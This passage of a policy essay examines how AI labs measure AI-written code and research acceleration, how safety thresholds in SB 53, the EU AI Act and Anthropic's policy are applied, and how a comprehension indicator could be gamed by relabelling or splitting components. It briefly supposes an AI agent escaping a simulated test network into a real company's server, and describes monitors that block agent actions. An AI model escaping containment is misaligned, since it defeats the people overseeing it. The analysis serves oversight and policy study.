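OpenAI later reported that Codex accounts for 99.8 percent of the output tokens generated within the company each week. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model produces, so the figure excludes code typed by people. Codex's share for the average worker was lower, at more than 85 percent, because heavy users dominate the total. For example, if one worker generates a million tokens, all with Codex, and another generates 1,000, of which 700 come from Codex, the average of their two shares is 85 percent,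 but Codex's share of all the tokens is 99.97 percent.

### What developers say, and what software records

Surveys produce lower numbers, partly because they cover ordinary companies as well as AI laboratories. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found in its 2026 survey that AI generated 47 percent of code (Cross, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, 2026). The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. On average, they estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42 percent of their work in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Sonar's figure is lower than JetBrains' even though its wording is broader, perhaps because its respondents described an earlier year or did different kinds of work.

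People can badly misjudge how AI affects their own work. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower, according to METR researcher Thomas Kwa. The experiment didn't test how well developers judge how much code AI wrote, but there is no obvious reason why they should be much better at that.

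Another approach is to examine the code itself. A study in the journal *Science*, which Nolan cites, found that AI had written about 29 percent of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Like the results of a crime victim survey, this figure comes from outside the organisations under scrutiny. But it covers only one language, and the average may differ from the share of code AI writes inside an AI laboratory.

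Automatic records don't rely on memory, but they depend on rules that someone has to choose. In barazany.dev's *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)*, an engineer reports that 65 percent of commits, or saved sets of changes, named an AI as co-author. That figure is a minimum, because some colleagues worked entirely with Claude Code but committed by hand, which left out the label.

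Anthropic uses a more elaborate method for the statistics it offers customers. When a team merges a pull request, a set of proposed changes, the software compares the added lines with what Claude Code produced in recent sessions. It ignores blank lines, lines with only a bracket, and files that look automatically generated. The denominator of Anthropic's own 80 percent figure includes some automatically generated lines, so the figure on a customer's dashboard may not be comparable with the one Anthropic announced.

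### One file, counted seven ways

Suppose an AI system drafts a file of 200 lines. A programmer rewrites 40 of them, approves the other 160 and merges the file in a single pull request. Assume all the lines are the same length and each rewritten line replaces one of the AI's.

| What the measure counts | Calculation | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft lines the programmer first accepted, ignoring later edits | 200 of 200 | 100% |
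| Accepted characters, by Google's 2024 formula | 200 of 240 | 83% |
| The same formula, if the programmer pastes in the 40 new lines | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| AI lines still unchanged in the merged file | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Unchanged AI lines, leaving the rewritten lines out altogether | 160 of 160 | 100% |
| Pull requests with at least one AI line | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Files that AI wrote with no human edits | 0 of 1 | 0% |

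The first and sixth rows resemble counts on Anthropic's customer dashboard. The dashboard includes later-deleted lines in its tally of accepted lines, and counts a pull request as "with Claude Code" if it has even one AI-written line. Both counts are reasonable for a manager who wants to know how often staff use the tool, but they don't measure how much of the finished code came from AI.

In the second row, Google's formula gives 83 percent instead of 80 because it counts the 40 discarded AI lines as well as their replacements. The last row uses the strictest rule, which would not count any of the file as AI-written because a person changed part of it, although most of the text came straight from the AI.

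Anthropic also stops counting code as Claude's once developers have "substantially rewritten" it, meaning that more than 20 percent is different. The documentation does not specify whether this rule applies to each line or to a larger block. If it applies to each line, the AI share in the example is 80 percent when the programmer changed the 40 lines heavily, and 100 percent when the programmer only renamed a variable in each. If it applies to the whole file, the 40 rewritten lines are exactly 20 percent, so all 200 lines count as AI-written, but rewriting one more line would reduce the AI share to zero.

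These figures all measure text, and none of them measures how well the programmer understands the file. The programmer may have studied the 160 approved lines closely, or approved them after a glance because the tests passed.

### Who wrote a line that two authors changed

A single line can have both a human and an AI author if one edits what the other wrote. The software tool described on Pkg Stats' *ai-attribution* page puts such lines in a separate "mixed" category. Its sample report lists 142 AI lines, 38 human lines and 4 mixed ones, and gives the AI share as 77 percent. The mixed lines are in the denominator but not the numerator, which in effect counts them as human. This hardly matters with only four mixed lines, but it could halve the AI share in a codebase where people lightly edit most of what AI writes.

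Moving code can also distort the count. If a person asks Claude to move an old function to another file, the change may appear as new lines that match Claude's output, although a human wrote them years earlier. Code that a programmer copies from a chatbot into an editor may be counted as human-written, since there may be no coding session to match it with. In these cases the records show which tool last handled the text, and may be wrong about who worked out what the code should do.

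Counting lines also gives more weight to whoever writes longer code. In METR's experiment, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. Kwa calculates that their finished work was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI, with a "sketchy" central estimate of 1.83. If AI needed 1.83 lines to do what a person does in one, an AI that wrote 80 percent of the lines would provide about 69 percent of the functionality. This is only a rough guide, because newer models may be more or less concise and the experiment compared tasks rather than individual lines.

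AI's share of the code can also rise without AI taking over any work people used to do. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand, then starts asking AI for another 400 lines of charts and small tools that the team had managed without. AI now writes 80 percent of the code, though the team still writes its usual 100 lines. Kwa describes colleagues at METR producing this kind of barely useful code, including a web page showing the dependencies between a project's tasks. The 80 percent figure is accurate, but it would be a poor measure of how much of their work people had handed over to AI.

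### An incentive that could reverse

At present, AI companies have reason to prefer a high figure because it suggests that their models are good enough for their own engineers, who are among the most demanding customers. Redwood Research argued that Amodei had an incentive to imply both that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. Nolan (2026) noted at the time that the June 2026 report came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI was planning a share sale too, and The Next Web observed that claims about AI coding helped justify its enormous spending on computers.

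Middle managers may add to the pressure. The Next Web cites machine learning engineer Han-Chung Lee, who argues that companies typically produce internal figures on AI productivity to meet adoption targets and that nobody outside can audit them. His criticism is general and is not evidence that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI inflated a particular number.

Some of what Anthropic publishes goes against this incentive to exaggerate. In its June report, the company used the lower of two available figures and explained why the other was higher. It also warned that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The customer dashboard counts only code that the software can match to Claude with high confidence.

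The incentive could reverse if a law, a contract or a company's own safety policy required someone to show that they understood each component labelled AI-built. Each of these components would then take up an engineer's time, and might delay a release if nobody could explain it, so reporting a low AI share would save money. This is an inference, and no developer is known to have understated its AI share for this reason.

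In New York, the victim had a reason to overstate the value of the stolen suitcase for an insurance claim, while the commander had a reason to understate it before a Compstat meeting. Similarly, an AI company could call a file AI-written when selling its coding tool, and human-written with AI assistance when deciding whether the duty applies.

Several existing counting rules, though designed for other purposes, would help a company that wanted to report a lower share of AI-written code. Anthropic's dashboard considers only Claude sessions from the 21 days before a merge and the two days after it, so code that Claude finished 22 days before the merge would count as human work. If a company had to show that people understood its AI-written components, it could exempt one by delaying the merge for an extra day. Some American police officers similarly delayed recording complaints until they had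 solved the cases.

Light editing could have the same effect if "AI-built" meant that no person had changed the code. Suppose AI drafted 800 of a developer's 1,000 files, and programmers then made small changes to 500 of those 800. Only 300 files would count as AI-built, so the duty would no longer cover 500 files that AI had largely written. A developer could also limit the duty to merged code, which would exclude most throwaway scripts. But a script that someone runs once may still produce the experimental result that the company uses to decide how to train its next model.

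A company that has told investors AI writes 80 percent of its code would find it awkward to tell a regulator 30 percent. But it could defend both numbers if the first counted all code written with AI assistance and the second counted only AI-written code that nobody had edited. The two statements might also come from different departments, years apart.

A stronger objection is that who typed the code will matter less as people stop typing it. If AI writes nearly every line, a developer can't plausibly claim that humans wrote half. The dispute would then probably move to who directed the work, where the boundaries are even less clear.

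In Anthropic's index of automation in its research, published in September 2026, Claude was rated "Lead" for 26% of R&D work and fully autonomous for none of it (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026). The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out the work, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

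In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. A duty would have covered none of this work if it applied only where AI worked fully autonomously, about a quarter if it applied where AI led, and nearly all if it included collaboration.

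## Rules that let AI developers decide what is covered

No law or company policy discussed here requires a developer to show that people understand its AI-built components. But developers already have to decide whether other safety rules cover a model, a release or an experiment. Like police classifying a theft near the $1,000 line, a developer may benefit from answering one way, and outsiders may find the decision hard to check.

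### Compute and revenue thresholds in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes any later training the developer adds. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would become covered if the developer fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10²⁵.

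Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter reporting duties, and developers with no frontier model have none of these duties.

The revenue threshold makes sense because a university or a start-up may not have the staff to write such reports, and the computing threshold makes sense because computing power is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is. But revenue lags behind a company's importance. A developer that first passes $500 million in February does not count as large until the following January, by which time it may have trained several more models.

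Developers add up their own computing operations, using records that only they hold. The state does not check the total in advance, but the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Revenue is easier to verify because auditors and tax authorities also check it.

SB 53 also covers some of what happens before a release. Large developers must send summaries to the state's emergency services office, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. This closes a gap, since a company can use a model extensively without ever selling it. But the developers carry out the assessments themselves, and the public has no right to see the summaries.

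The law defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing severe risks, uses the term in its ordinary meaning and leaves the statutory definition to separate compliance documents. Both choices are defensible, since a court needs a definition it can apply and a company may want its policy to cover dangers that nobody can quantify. But as a result, "catastrophic risk" may cover different things in two documents from the same company.

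### The European thresholds and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. Developers therefore have less control over this label than over the ones in their own policies, though the Commission still depends on them for most of the facts.

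In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that a company modifying someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company could use 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations on its changes and avoid those duties, although a new model trained with that much would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

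The rule sensibly exempts a small firm that adapts a model to answer customers' questions from documenting training it did not do. But the computing power used to change a model is a poor measure of how much the change matters. Someone can remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, and the resulting model may be much more dangerous.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. In 2026 this led to a dispute over whether the exclusion covers tests a developer runs in its own laboratory. If it does, the Act does not apply to those tests, however capable the model is.

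The exclusion applies to "any research, testing or development activity" before release, which describes most laboratory experiments. It does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent in a simulated network, and the agent escapes and enters a real company's server. The developer could say that it planned a laboratory test, while a regulator could say that the test had become a real-world one.

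Laboratories test unreleased models and also use them for ordinary work. The Act's preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes can stay outside the rules for general-purpose models if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes code for a public product may not meet these conditions, but a developer could describe the same week's work as either testing the model or using it to build the product.

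The exclusion has a good purpose. Researchers try many things that fail, and having to report each one would slow down their work, including safety research. A narrower exclusion could exempt small experiments while still requiring reports on those in which a powerful model can reach real systems. California's law comes closer to this for the largest developers, because they must report on internal use even without a release.

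### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Disputes over release labels began before SB 53 took effect, when developers' commitments to report were voluntary. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. In 2023 it had promised the US government to publish reports on significant new models within an agreed scope. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental".

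Google answered that it releases experimental models in a limited way to gather feedback and improve them before a full launch. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a report later in April, but by then people had been using the model for weeks, and they needed the information as much as later users did.

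OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without the safety report that usually accompanied its major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In May, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, an existing OpenAI model. The company then published some of GPT-4.1's safety results.

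OpenAI's reason is stronger than Google's if the purpose of a report is to warn about new abilities, because a weaker model should add few. But "frontier" then means ahead of the developer's other models, and the developer decides which differences matter. Neither case shows that a company chose the label to avoid a report. Both had plausible reasons, and both published something later, after public criticism.

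SB 53 would settle the OpenAI case, because a model that used enough computing power is a frontier model whatever its developer calls it. The Google case is less clear, because the law requires a report when a developer deploys a model, and giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. That exception is necessary because outside testers need access before the report is written, but a developer could try to claim it for a public release whose stated purpose is feedback.

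### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems that automate or greatly speed up research. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet the threshold through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which applies when the company observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. For this second condition, automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

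The earlier rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. If progress normally adds 10 points a year to some score but once added 12, the company needs 24 points a year to meet the threshold rather than 20. Using the fastest period guards against mistaking an ordinary good year for acceleration by AI, but the company also meets the threshold later.

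In April 2026 Anthropic reworded the definition. The previous version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the rate of progress and said in its revision log that this did not significantly change the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

The two readings differ greatly, as a calculation with the policy's own example shows. Suppose a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal progress on algorithms (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

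Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, so tripling their output takes more than tripling their speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which research labour and computing power matter equally. In that model, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a threefold speed-up in algorithms needs a ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times at the start and perhaps 10 times now, because later discoveries are harder to make, but she calls these figures very uncertain.

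A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled its rate of progress. In informal reports cited by Cotra, Anthropic staff estimated their speed-up at about 12 times. METR's experiment with programmers found that people judge this poorly, but even if the staff exaggerated greatly, the true figure would still be above two. Anthropic had a sound reason for its choice, because the speed at which models become more capable is what matters for safety. It also announced the new wording and published the changes, as the Home Office had done with its one-crime-per-report rule, so outsiders can allow for the difference.

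Anthropic had found an earlier version of the threshold difficult to apply. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like." The evidence in its February risk report included internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and an internal survey on the use of its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

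In a review published in May, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised the survey's size and the way it framed its questions. It also thought the argument had missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. These criticisms do not show that Anthropic had crossed the line in February.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

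For its planned share sale, Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of one paragraph:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
| --- | --- |
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
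| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The company said it based the last decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

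Anthropic decided that it was covered, although the wording would have let it wait by citing the uncertainty in its observations and saying it was still studying them. There is also a good reason to include the word "expect" in the rule. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the company has already done the research that caused it, so a rule based only on observation would take effect late.

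The decision may have put little burden on Anthropic. The policy says that at the threshold the company will pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to check them, assess its models' alignment, improve its testing of safeguards, and publish reports that an outside expert reviews. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. The policy also lists stricter measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but the company does not commit to taking them on its own.

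Anthropic also had reasons to disclose in November. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk, and some may be attracted to a company whose models speed up its own research. These incentives are inferred, and they don't show why Anthropic decided as it did. Still, they make the case weaker evidence that a developer would declare itself covered by a rule when doing so meant delaying a product.

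The logging plan is the closest of these measures to a duty to keep track of AI-built work. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might lose visibility into some processes, in ways that could make them difficult for people to understand and control. Complete logs would help, but the company initially decides which activities are "critical" enough to log, and a reviewer would have difficulty finding an experiment that was not logged.

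Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said it was still evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow. It did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Readers could therefore see that the threshold had been met but had little evidence for checking the decision.

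Anthropic could also revise the threshold later. Its policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, so another change would not be unusual.

### An estimate of 1.97

Anthropic had come close to the threshold months earlier. In its August risk report, which covered February to July, it still rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently than before because its models had begun to reach the maximum scores on the best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace.

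The estimate was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

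METR was right about the wording. The public statement gave the central estimate accurately but left out the uncertainty that mattered most to readers who knew the threshold. The company's estimate may have been honest, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the acceleration threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

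### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's larger investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for evidence.

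METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, also with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The result depends on which models are counted:

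| Models counted | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's, before METR added the latest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's, including those models | 1.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the first figure from an Anthropic report and the other two from METR. The 95 percent confidence interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

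Counting internal models is right for measuring how fast Anthropic is improving. METR dated models by when most employees could use them, so a model that never went on sale still counted. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, and that the internal models make this argument hard to defend. An outsider cannot include internal models without the company's help, so a measure limited to releases could miss much of the acceleration.

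On 6 November, four days before Anthropic announced its decision, Cotra concluded from the public version of the report that the company had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. The policy's wording supports her reading, because it requires only that AI's role in the doubling be plausible. But the index alone is not enough to establish a doubling when the interval begins at 1.5.

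In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, an analysis of what might slow research down, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI was now the main cause of the acceleration. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

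Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a good reason, because rivals could copy methods they learned were working, and a faster race would leave everyone less time for safety. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed material would have been dangerous to publish.

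METR's access was still far better than what most outside reviewers get, and its terms were better than in some of its own earlier work. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review as well as redact it, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that evidence is missing.

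People outside the company still usually rely on its own reports. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, welcomed these reports as a gain in transparency in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewer. This makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer, although the trust is itself part of the company's governance.

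Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Members of Congress could then examine the forecasts behind the November decision without Anthropic having to reveal them to its competitors.

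## A comprehension indicator that rises while understanding stands still

METR set out to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development, not how well Anthropic's staff understand the work Claude does for them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that no frontier laboratory publishes a figure for staff understanding. They also knew of no published scheme that lets development continue only if the people responsible can show they understand what they are building. A comprehension indicator is therefore still hypothetical, but researchers have proposed several things it could count.

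### Reviews, quizzes and defects

Code review, in which a second programmer reads a change before the team merges it, is the easiest thing to count. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024, before coding agents were common. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, though this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

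By June 2026, the number of comments that reviewers left per thousand lines had fallen to 46 percent of its early 2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36 percent for changes with it. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183 percent. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that reviewers were writing at least as many comments as before, but spreading them over nearly three times as much code. Cleaner code needs fewer comments, so the fall does not prove that reviewers understood less. But an organisation that published only its review rate could have reported a steady 80 percent throughout.

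A more direct method is to ask people questions about the code. Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* describes a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it, although both groups took about the same time to finish the task. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) measured how well developers understood code they had produced themselves, and noted that such studies are still rare. To turn quiz scores into a share of components, a laboratory would have to choose a pass mark. An engineer with the AI group's average score would just pass if the mark were 50 percent but fail if it were 55.

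Testing individuals can also miss a loss of understanding across a team, which *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) calls "cognitive debt". *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reports that researchers use "comprehension debt" for the gap in one person's understanding. If 1,000 engineers each understood a different one of 1,000 components, a comprehension indicator would read 100 percent even if nobody could explain how the components worked together.

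*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, several of which concern oversight. One would use software to record how much time researchers spend reviewing AI output. Another would sample AI-generated work, such as code changes and experiment analyses, and track how many samples had defects at each level of human review. The second measure could show whether reviews work, because errors that a hasty reviewer missed may turn up later. But it measures understanding only indirectly, and the results may arrive after the defects have caused harm.

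Chan and colleagues warn that one company might count a quick glance as human review while another counts only a detailed audit. They also warn that companies might understate how much they have automated because they fear government intervention.

*Supervised vs Unsupervised Code* (Vaughan, 2026) proposes reporting how much merged code a team produced at each of four levels of supervision. This is more informative than a single percentage for AI-written code, but each level has a target range, such as 10 to 20 percent for fully autonomous work and 30 to 40 percent for lightly supervised work. A team with 25 percent of its code in the autonomous category could meet the target for that category by relabeling a fifth of that code as "lightly supervised".

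### What laboratories and regulators use now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents, and the use of computing power. In August 2026 one monitoring system blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions, IT之家 reported. Another system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person for review. These figures help show how closely Anthropic watches its agents, but not whether anyone could explain the code the agents wrote.

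OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. It also reports that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest published proxy for understanding. But the rate counts an engineer who spots a flaw in the code the same as one who sees a failed test and tells the agent to try again.

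Regulators do not fill this gap. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the first transparency laws for frontier AI did not focus on how far companies had automated their research, and that outsiders depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the law does not clearly specify how much those people must understand. An operator could also know what a product can and cannot do even if nobody at the developer understands its code.

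### An oral examination for research teams

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", which resembles a thesis defence. Independent auditors choose a "contribution", a meaningful piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs and that a person or team is accountable for. It could be an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how the company trains its models. The auditors study the code and records, then call the people responsible at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.

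The team must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without asking an AI for the answers. Different members can answer different questions, but someone must be able to answer each important one. The team doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry could. If the team fails, it must pause any release that depends on the work until it has fixed the problem.

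The pass rate from a random sample of such audits would be a better indicator than any of the counts above, because auditors would test what people know. The definition of a contribution also does not depend on how much of it AI wrote, so a company could not avoid an audit by calling the work human-led. But no laboratory has tried the method, and its grading standards are immature. The proposed pilot would need at least 22 audits, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours from the laboratory's staff.

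### A laboratory with 1,000 components

A percentage of all components would be simpler to report and easier to distort. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory promises that people will understand at least 80 percent of its AI-built components. It has 1,000 components, 800 of them AI-built, and someone has shown that they understand 320 of those 800, so the indicator is 40 percent.

The laboratory then reviews its labels. It finds 300 AI-built components that an engineer approved but nobody understands, and relabels them "human-led". It relabels another 100 that nobody understands as "experimental", a category the promise does not cover.

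| Step | Understood | In scope | Indicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels | 320 | 800 | 40% |
| 300 components become "human-led" | 320 | 500 | 64% |
| 100 more become "experimental" | 320 | 400 | 80% |

The laboratory has met its target although nobody has learned anything. It still runs 480 AI-built components that nobody understands, but only 80 of them now affect the indicator.

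Approval is a poor reason to call a component human-led, because people can approve code they do not understand. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers described accepting working code before they could explain it. One said that when people could not understand the code behind a bug, they asked AI to find and fix the fault and then ran tests. An engineer who works this way would have approved both the original code and the repair, and might be unable to explain either.

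Let A be the number of AI-built components in scope and U the number that someone understands. If the laboratory removes k components that nobody understands, the indicator becomes:

U / (A − k)

To reach a target t, it needs to remove:

k = A − U / t

For a target of 80 percent, k = 800 − 320 / 0.8 = 400. As with Southwark's detection rate, each removal raises the percentage by more than the previous one did.

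To reach 80 percent honestly, the laboratory's staff would have to understand 640 of the 800 components, 320 more than at the start. If an engineer needs two days to learn each one, that would take 640 working days. Relabeling 400 components instead would take about 33 hours, assuming five minutes per label.

As with cancelled crimes, excluding components raises the indicator only if they are less well understood than the rest. This can happen without intent to mislead, because people have often spent less time studying experimental code than code that customers use. A rise after an exclusion is therefore a reason to examine the excluded components, but doesn't prove that anyone gamed the measure.

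Relabelling can also weaken an audit that draws its sample from the laboratory's list. At the start, nobody understood 60 percent of the components in scope, so auditing six at random would give a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. After the relabelling, that share is 20 percent, and auditors would need to check about 21 components for the same chance.

### Splitting and merging

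The laboratory can also raise the indicator by splitting components that are already understood, without moving anything out of scope. If it splits 100 of them into three parts each, and someone understands every part, it adds 200 items to both the understood count and the total. The indicator then rises from 40 percent (320 out of 800) to 52 percent (520 out of 1,000).

If splitting adds x understood items, the indicator becomes (U + x) / (A + x). Reaching a target t takes:

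x = (tA − U) / (1 − t)

With the original numbers and a target of 80 percent, x is 320 / 0.2, or 1,600. The laboratory could reach the target by dividing each of its 320 understood components into six, for a score of 1,920 out of 2,400.

The laboratory can also raise the indicator by merging the components that nobody understands. If it combines these 480 components into groups of six, it has 80 large ones instead, and the indicator becomes 320 out of 400, again 80 percent.

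Programmers have good reasons to divide software into smaller parts, which are often easier to understand and test, but a team that divided only the parts it already understood would be more suspicious. Comprehension audits would face a similar problem. A single contribution can include hundreds of code changes, so whoever decides where one contribution ends and the next begins can affect the pass rate.

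### Matching the laboratory's moves to police practice

The police cases include a counterpart for each of these changes, and for a few others that a laboratory could make.

| Unit | What the laboratory does | Closest police practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Calls AI-written code "human-led" because someone approved it | Downgrading an offence to a category outside the headline figure |
| Code | Counts approval as proof of understanding | Clearing crimes with a burglar's doubtful confessions |
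| Experiments | Leaves an experiment out of the log | Sending a victim away without taking a report |
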